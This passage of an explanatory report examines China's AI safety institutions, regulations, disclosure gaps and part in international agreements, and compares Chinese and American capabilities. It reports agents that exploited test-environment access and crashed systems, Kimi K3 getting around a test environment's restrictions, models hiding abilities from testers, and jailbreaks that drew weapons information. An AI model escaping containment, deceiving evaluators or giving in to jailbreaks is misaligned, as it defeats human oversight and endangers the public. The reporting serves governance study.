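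The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's parameters makes it worse. They say they will add the risk if such evidence appears. The omission is debatable, because if an agent built on an open-weight model started copying itself between computers, the developer could not switch off the model or update every copy. Tse and colleagues describe the same weaknesses when they discuss misuse.

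Z.ai's involvement shows that a leading developer is willing to help write such guidance, but not that the company follows it. Concordia both helps write the frameworks and publishes much of the English-language reporting on whether Chinese AI safety is improving.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment calls it China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. In Chinese it is called a research network, which is more accurate than "association". Its members are existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

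Two CnAISDA members did much of its early work. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, headed by the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organised the association's event at the summit, according to the Tsinghua institute's notice, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the first main session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could use AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (*Special Edition* of Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China).

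Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government and employs its own staff to test models. CnAISDA brings experts together and represents them abroad, but its founders did not set it up to test models. If the British institute wanted to compare methods for measuring models' cyberattack skills, CnAISDA could arrange a meeting, but a member such as Shanghai AI Laboratory would have to do the technical work.

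AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that CnAISDA has leading experts but faces obstacles in turning their ambitions into influence. A warning from one of its members doesn't oblige a company to delay a release, so CnAISDA is more useful for contact than for enforcement.

CAICT is closer to a testing body. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of safety evaluations in 2026. Participants can earn certificates, and CAICT publishes results, but a company that expects to do badly can choose not to register.

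### What companies promise and what they publish

*AI Safety in China* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed AI Safety Commitments by early 2025. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. American and European companies had made similar promises. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes the researcher Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers.

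Companies can keep most of those promises without telling the public what they found. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 of them had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. Another 813 had no safety disclosure. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no specific result.

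SemiAnalysis ignored general statements that a company had tested a model, and it didn't apply a result for one version to the others, as the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) explains in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين*. Under this strict method, a company that released a model in ten sizes and published results for only the largest would score 10%. The count also includes 116 research models and goes back to years when few companies anywhere published such tests. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies, so we can't tell from the 3.6% figure how far behind the Chinese ones are. The figure also leaves out any testing they do in private.

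It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of its dangerous abilities in all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches. By this fairer comparison, the American companies publish more that outsiders can check about the most advanced models.

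Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests partly fill this gap, but they cover models that are already available, and testing an open-weight model after its release is too late.

Chinese companies disclose some problems with their AI agents. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched the companies' technical papers for such problems. He works for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank often critical of Beijing. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments had left open, and some that crashed internal systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking an outside organisation.

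OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed such incidents, although American law didn't require it. Chinese rules from 2025 require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases. Colville concludes that a company's wish to be open may not be enough.

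Safeguards against misuse have been weak too. In December 2025, Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reported that China Media Project's staff had used a simple trick to get weapons instructions from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models within minutes. OpenAI had blocked the same trick long before. According to DeepSeek's own papers, such tricks work on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models.

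Practice has changed somewhat since then. Headlines in AI Safety in China from September and October 2026 mention a staged release of GLM-5.3, limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks and a new safety department at ByteDance. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that Moonshot also began a review after researchers got dangerous information from its models.

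### What the law requires

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion and file it with the authorities. In practice, this covers the main chatbots. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to check for and calls for at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of the model's answers, at least 90% must be acceptable.

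The first group of risks on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government or divide the country. The list also includes discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A chatbot could meet this standard without anyone measuring how much it would help a trained biologist make a virus more dangerous. The filing rule also doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

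Labelling rules followed in September 2025, requiring providers to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for violations in 2026. The rules are hard to enforce on open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers can remove the labels.

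Rules on human-like services, such as chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, took effect on 15 July 2026. They ban virtual partners for minors and add other protections for children. The regulator softened some of the companies' duties between the draft and the final version (AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

| Measure | Date | Status | Main concern |
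|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of public generative AI services | August 2023 | Binding | Political and other banned content, users' rights |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Binding | Deception and misinformation |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy guidance | Security, including "operational loss of control" |
| Rules on human-like services | July 2026 | Binding | Emotional harm, protection of children |
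| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Not binding | Wide range, including models that deceive their testers |
| National standard on agent safety | Being drafted | Would be binding | Security of AI agents |

The measures that mention severe risks either lack legal force or are still in draft. The Cybersecurity Law has an AI clause, but it added no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China*.

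"AI safety" can mean either content control or protection against catastrophe, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. These two goals can conflict. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the Party's control of information is built into Chinese models and spreads abroad with them. A foreign government could want China's help in testing for biological risks and still reject its ideas about acceptable political speech.

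The filing system could still be useful for severe risks. Regulators already require companies to assess a chatbot before launch, and they could add tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. But the current tests mainly check how the public version answers. Testing for dangerous abilities also requires finding out what a model can do without its safeguards, which takes different experts and secure facilities. For open-weight models, what the model can do without safeguards matters more than how the public version answers.

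### How serious is the official concern?

Official statements have become more specific since 2024. In July 2024 a major Party meeting called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", which could have referred to almost any AI risk, and listed the subject alongside biological security and natural disasters (AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review*). The May 2026 policy on agents named loss of control and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, warned about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Two weeks later, Framework 3.0 described models that hide their abilities from testers or acquire computing resources without permission.

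Chinese regulators who worry about escaping agents also have a domestic example. The Standard reports that in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Other evidence suggests that severe risks are still a low priority. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over human-level AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China). The safety benchmark that authorities began to build in July 2026 responds to more ordinary concerns, such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned about advanced AI in September, he was referring to the threat that American models pose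 to Chinese infrastructure.

China Media Project objects more broadly that the Party sees AI mainly as a source of national strength and keeps its own political goals at the centre, which limits what Chinese scientists and companies can do about safety. State media coverage fits this view. China Daily described American calls for a slowdown as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

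That reaction is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government can fear loss of control and also distrust a proposal from its competitors. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China takes this position in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. She also thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open-weight models, but expects it would then close off access rather than share what had happened.

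Officials' concern is probably real, because they have little to gain from describing these dangers in technical documents written for Chinese companies. But no rule yet requires companies to measure a model's most dangerous abilities before release. The planned standard on agents could be the first to do so. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated news summary that cites Bloomberg, reports that officials are also preparing wider standards and legislation, but gives no timetable.

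## Which international AI safety bodies and agreements include China?

China takes part in most of the broad international discussions of AI risk. It signed the closing statements of three of the four AI summits held between 2023 and early 2026, and it supports the United Nations' work on the subject. It does not belong to the network through which AI safety institutes compare their tests, and it has not signed the Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI. In September 2026 it agreed with the United States to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of the agreements China has joined is legally binding.

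| Forum | Date | China's role | US role | What they agreed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | Signed | Signed | To study and discuss the risks of frontier AI | No |
| Bletchley statement on testing | Nov 2023 | Not included | Joined | Governments should help test models before and after release | No |
| Geneva talks | May 2024 | Took part | Took part | No joint statement | No |
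| Seoul leaders' declaration | May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Cooperation between safety institutes | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | To work on thresholds for severe risks | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Sept 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | To keep AI consistent with human rights and democracy | Yes, for states that ratify it |
| Statement on nuclear weapons | Nov 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Humans should control decisions to use them | No |
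| Network of AI safety institutes | Nov 2024 | Not a member | Founding member | Shared methods and joint tests | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Jan 2025, Feb 2026 | Backed it | Backed only the first edition | A common summary of the evidence | No |
| Paris summit statement | Feb 2025 | Signed | Refused | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed July 2025 | Proposed it | No part in the proposal | Cooperation on development and rules | Left open in the proposal |
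| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Created Aug 2025 | Supports both | Voted against the panel's members | Yearly reports and meetings | No |
| New Delhi declaration | Feb 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Wider access to AI, voluntary cooperation | No |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Sept 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | To discuss risks and report incidents | No |
| Understanding on military AI | Nov 2026 | Agreed, by the American account | Agreed | Humans involved in major military operations | No |
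| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Since Oct 2023 | Scientists only | Scientists only | Proposed red lines for AI systems | No |

### The dispute over Bletchley

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In September, James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed that the government had invited China. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the field.

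Some MPs in the governing Conservative Party who were critical of Beijing objected to the invitation. That month, newspapers had revealed the arrest of a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, a case that prosecutors dropped two years later. Shortly before the summit, former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing treats AI as a tool of state control and national security, and that Britain should work on AI with its allies.

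Sunak replied to the critics in a speech on 26 October, arguing that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted that inviting China had not been the easy choice.

Even if Truss was right about Beijing's aims, the invitation was not necessarily a mistake. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may still want to prevent AI accidents, and discussing them in general terms gives it little help with surveillance. Her objection is stronger against showing Chinese officials how Western governments test models. The organisers made a similar distinction when Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said beforehand that China might not belong in some sessions for like-minded countries.

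China took part on the first day, which included eight roundtables on subjects such as misuse and loss of control. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, said at the opening that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent also sent representatives.

China then joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies that each country could adapt to its own laws, but they did not commit to testing models or delaying releases.

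On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies. They agreed that governments should have a role in testing advanced models before and after release. China was not among the governments that backed this statement, which were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU.

The British government got the Chinese signature it had asked for on a declaration about catastrophic risk. It conceded little in return, since the more sensitive talks went ahead without China. But the declaration didn't secure China's support for the texts that followed.

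### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments issued two statements at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and China endorsed neither. Ten countries and the EU adopted the first at a leaders' session on 21 May, which China did not attend. That session was a smaller gathering, mainly of the G7 countries and a few partners, so China's absence is weak evidence of its views.

China attended the ministers' session the following day but did not back its statement. The EU and 27 countries, including India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, did. They agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Their examples included models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. This was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. That may be why China did not back the statement, but the reason isn't clear.

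Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The companies agreed to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. Zhipu signed for itself and did not represent China.

China signed the final statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as did about 60 countries in all, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi Jinping's special representative. The statement dealt mainly with access to AI, its effects on work and its energy use. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not do enough on national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned in his speech against excessive regulation and against partnerships with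 authoritarian governments.

The list of Paris signatories is therefore poor evidence of which governments take severe risks seriously. A government could sign because it wanted cheaper access to AI, and Britain refused partly because it wanted more in the text about security.

China, Britain and the United States all endorsed the declaration that followed the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries and international organisations. The declaration focused on spreading the benefits of AI, and the three countries could agree on it because its initiatives are voluntary. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI.

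### The network of safety institutes

AI safety institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU launched a formal network in San Francisco in November 2024. Most of these countries had already promised to cooperate on safety research in the Seoul leaders' declaration.

Members run joint tests to see whether different institutes get the same results. One exercise tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, so members wanted native speakers to check the answers. Singapore could supply Mandarin speakers, so the exercise didn't need China to take part.

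In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Two members had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network continued its work on comparing tests.

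When the network began, China had no national body of this kind to send. The China AI Safety and Development Association now represents China abroad, so the lack of a counterpart no longer fully explains China's absence from the network. However, an invitation might also have to include the association's member institutions that test models.

China did not help negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council was founded to protect human rights in Europe, but the United States, Japan and several other non-members took part in the negotiations. China can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the existing parties agree. Parties don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, so they could leave out some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

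### Scientific reports

The governments at Bletchley also supported a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. About 30 countries each nominated an adviser for the first full edition, published in January 2025, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

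This seat gives China real but limited influence. Advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say on the text. In the first edition, only Zeng's seat gave the Chinese government a role, because no government nominated the report's senior advisers. Those advisers included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who took her first degree at Tsinghua.

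The United States nominated an adviser to the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, but Yoshua Bengio confirmed to TIME that it declined to back the second, published in February 2026. China continued to support the report.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members summarise research each year without recommending policies. No more than two members may have the same nationality. The Secretary-General proposed the members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

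Two of the 40 members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, are Chinese. They serve in a personal capacity, so they don't officially represent Beijing, although members who work for institutions close to a government may find it hard to contradict it in public. China's formal role is its vote in the General Assembly.

### Who should run global governance?

The same UN resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the panel's findings. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. China can take part without a special invitation because the Dialogue is open to all UN members.

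That is one reason Beijing prefers the UN. In September 2026 a journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel but would also keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump, by contrast, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

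China and the United States have cooperated on AI at the UN. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and that July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their AI capabilities. Both passed without a vote, and neither is binding.

China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai, where it would probably have its headquarters. He warned that AI could end up limited to a few countries and companies. Chinese officials said the organisation would help countries coordinate their development plans, rules and technical standards, with particular attention to the global South. Three days before Li's speech, the White House published an AI plan that promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

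The proposal mainly concerned access to technology and who sets the rules. It also covered safety, but Li did not propose inspections or limits on dangerous models. In this case China would not need an invitation, and other governments would have to decide whether to join.

### Talks between scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the main track-two talks on severe risks, bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. Participants have included Yao, Zhang, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The first meeting was in England in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

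At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its abilities. In Venice that September, participants called for international funding of verification research. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to agree on red lines that other countries could check.

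The Beijing list came two months before ministers in Seoul began to discuss thresholds, and it went further. Chinese and Western scientists seem able to agree on what to prohibit. Governments find it harder to adopt such prohibitions because they have to accept the limits themselves. A Chinese or American professor can support a ban on self-replicating AI without knowing what their country's military is building.

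### From Geneva to the 2026 summits

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them. Officials from the White House and the State Department represented the United States, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no public second round before Biden left office.

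Biden and Xi reached one specific understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of the meeting, but the two governments set up no way to verify it. The understanding covers only the decision itself, so a military could still use AI to detect incoming missiles. If the AI gave a false warning, a leader with eight minutes to act on it would still formally be in control of the decision.

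The talks resumed under Trump, who visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) argued that the visit had made dialogue about AI more pragmatic. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less certain about what the new channels for consultation would achieve.

The first AI dialogue of Trump's second term took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" in the title means the first under the trade negotiations, since the Geneva talks took place two years earlier.

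### Two descriptions of one dialogue

The White House announced the results of Xi's state visit on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes both. The White House called the dialogue they announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue". The White House expected the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese government expected it in November.

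The difference in name comes from Trump, who dislikes the term artificial intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. Neither China's English text nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses that term.

In both texts, the governments agree to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. The American text refers to "superintelligence," but Trump's officials use that term for AI in general, so the two texts appear to have the same scope. Researchers normally use the term for a system far more capable than any human. If the American text had that meaning, the channel would cover no incident that could happen today.

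Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would bring China into the kind of discussion that Britain excluded it from at Bletchley. But Bessent didn't say whether he meant describing good practice or sharing test questions or results, which is more sensitive.

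The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported on 21 November that the next round of the US–China AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led the September round, and officials were using the trade talks to prepare the next one. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin, suggested that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. There seems to be no public report that the November round took place.

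Running the dialogue through trade negotiators helps because Bessent and He are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, but it also exposes the talks to trade disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China could easily protest against new chip rules by postponing a meeting on AI.

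### What the incident channel lacks

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but much of it remains undecided. The two governments have not said publicly who would staff it, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel covers only communication between the Chinese and US governments. For example, if an AI agent being tested by a company in Hangzhou broke into a hospital network in Ohio, the company would first have to notice and tell the Chinese authorities. Officials there would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report, perhaps before they knew how it happened. Someone in Washington would then have to receive the message and find the hospital.

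In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin focus on the first step and argue that AI companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report AI safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but the bills in Congress have stalled. The voluntary accord that leading American companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines.

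The American government also has limited means to check what companies tell it. Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of its main AI testing agency at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

China's government has more power over its companies but no single specialised agency to deal with such reports. Lee and Hedlin point out that the internet regulator, industry ministry, science ministry and others share the responsibility. They may understate what Beijing would receive, because China's 2025 rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents would probably cover an attack on a hospital, but they might not cover a model that deceived its testers without breaking into anything.

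The channel could still be useful despite these gaps, because two officials who know whom to call could prevent a misunderstanding even with little information. If a Chinese agent attacked an American power company by accident, for example, a prompt message from Beijing might persuade Washington that the attack wasn't deliberate. No one has tested whether Washington would believe such a message.

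### Military AI after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

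This would be much broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by Centrum.cz, adds that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control in general terms but named no limits on military systems. Bessent may have accurately described what the leaders said in private, but a Chinese official could deny it without contradicting anything Beijing has published.

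Its meaning is also unclear. For example, a commander might approve an operation and then let drones choose the targets without human involvement in each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

China's record at wider meetings on military AI is mixed. At The Hague in 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a general call for responsible use. It did not endorse the more detailed text from the 2024 Seoul summit, which the United States supported. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final document, and neither China nor the United States did.

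In November 2026 China and the Netherlands, host of the 2023 meeting, issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. They also agreed to keep talking about export controls, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad (*الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*). The statement commits China to support a process but doesn't specify which weapons or decisions any future rules would cover.

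## Would AI safety agreements work without China?

Some agreements would work without China. Governments don't need its help to compare ways of testing models, place evaluators inside their own countries' companies or prepare their hospitals for cyberattacks. A limit on how capable models may become would be harder to achieve without China. Estimates put Chinese developers four months to a year behind American ones, so if a limit applied only to American companies, Chinese ones would probably pass it within about a year.

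There are two practical arguments for including China in AI safety agreements. The first is that much of the danger remains if a limit binds only some of the developers who can build a dangerous system. The second is that neither China nor its competitors will hold back while the other side is free to go ahead. Both arguments depend on what companies and laboratories in China can build, not on where researchers studied.

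### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference in score was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The gap therefore looks wider in points than in months.

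A single model can also be further behind than the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The scores are also imprecise, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5 (155 to 166).

Epoch compared open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Some Chinese models are also closed, and a very strong one would make the gap between the countries smaller than four months. But Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly below Kimi K2.6.

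Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older American ones. The first test had 70 short tasks. A data analyst could do the easiest, while the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months before it, and V4-Pro matched an American model from five months before it.

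The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was never among the best models for hacking. AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

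AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had narrowed, but it may not have kept narrowing. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch used different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap had grown.

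When AI capabilities are improving quickly, a model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

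Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was describing AI in general, so his figure may differ from the figures for hacking.

### The gap in chips

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, and that Moonshot used less than a tenth as many, about 5.8 × 10²⁴, to train Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 2 points lower. xAI may have used 86 times as many operations to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, but the two models scored about the same.

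Epoch calls its estimates for the two American models speculative. Even if the GPT-5 figure is double the true value, Moonshot would still have used less than a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI.

Part of the explanation is that later developers can use methods that others have already published. Efficient designs and distillation probably explain some of the rest. Companies also need chips to run experiments, serve customers and, increasingly, run AI agents that help build the next model. The American advantage in chips could therefore matter more in future than it has so far.

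### What a partial agreement can achieve

Suppose six laboratories can build dangerous systems, four in the United States and two in China, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The total risk is about 6% a year. A rule that cuts a laboratory's risk by three-quarters would reduce the total to about 3% if it covered only the four American laboratories, and to about 1.5% if it covered all six. The partial agreement would achieve two-thirds of the possible reduction, so the coverage argument is only partly right for accidents of this kind.

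The case for including China is much stronger for open-weight models, since their developers can't recall them after release. If American companies agreed to hold back any model that could plan an attack on a power grid, and a company in Hangzhou published one five months later, a criminal in Ohio could run it at home. The agreement would have given American power companies five months to prepare.

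Such an attacker wouldn't need much money. At advertised prices, one run on AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused to help with hacking tasks, but it usually complied when the testers asked again.

Coverage has other gaps besides China. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly leaves out open models, including American ones.

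Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. An agreement that banned all open-weight releases would deprive defenders of useful tools. One that covered only models with dangerous abilities would avoid most of that loss, but would still need Chinese developers to take part.

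### The racing argument

Two hypothetical blocs, A and B, can each restrain their AI companies or let them race. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
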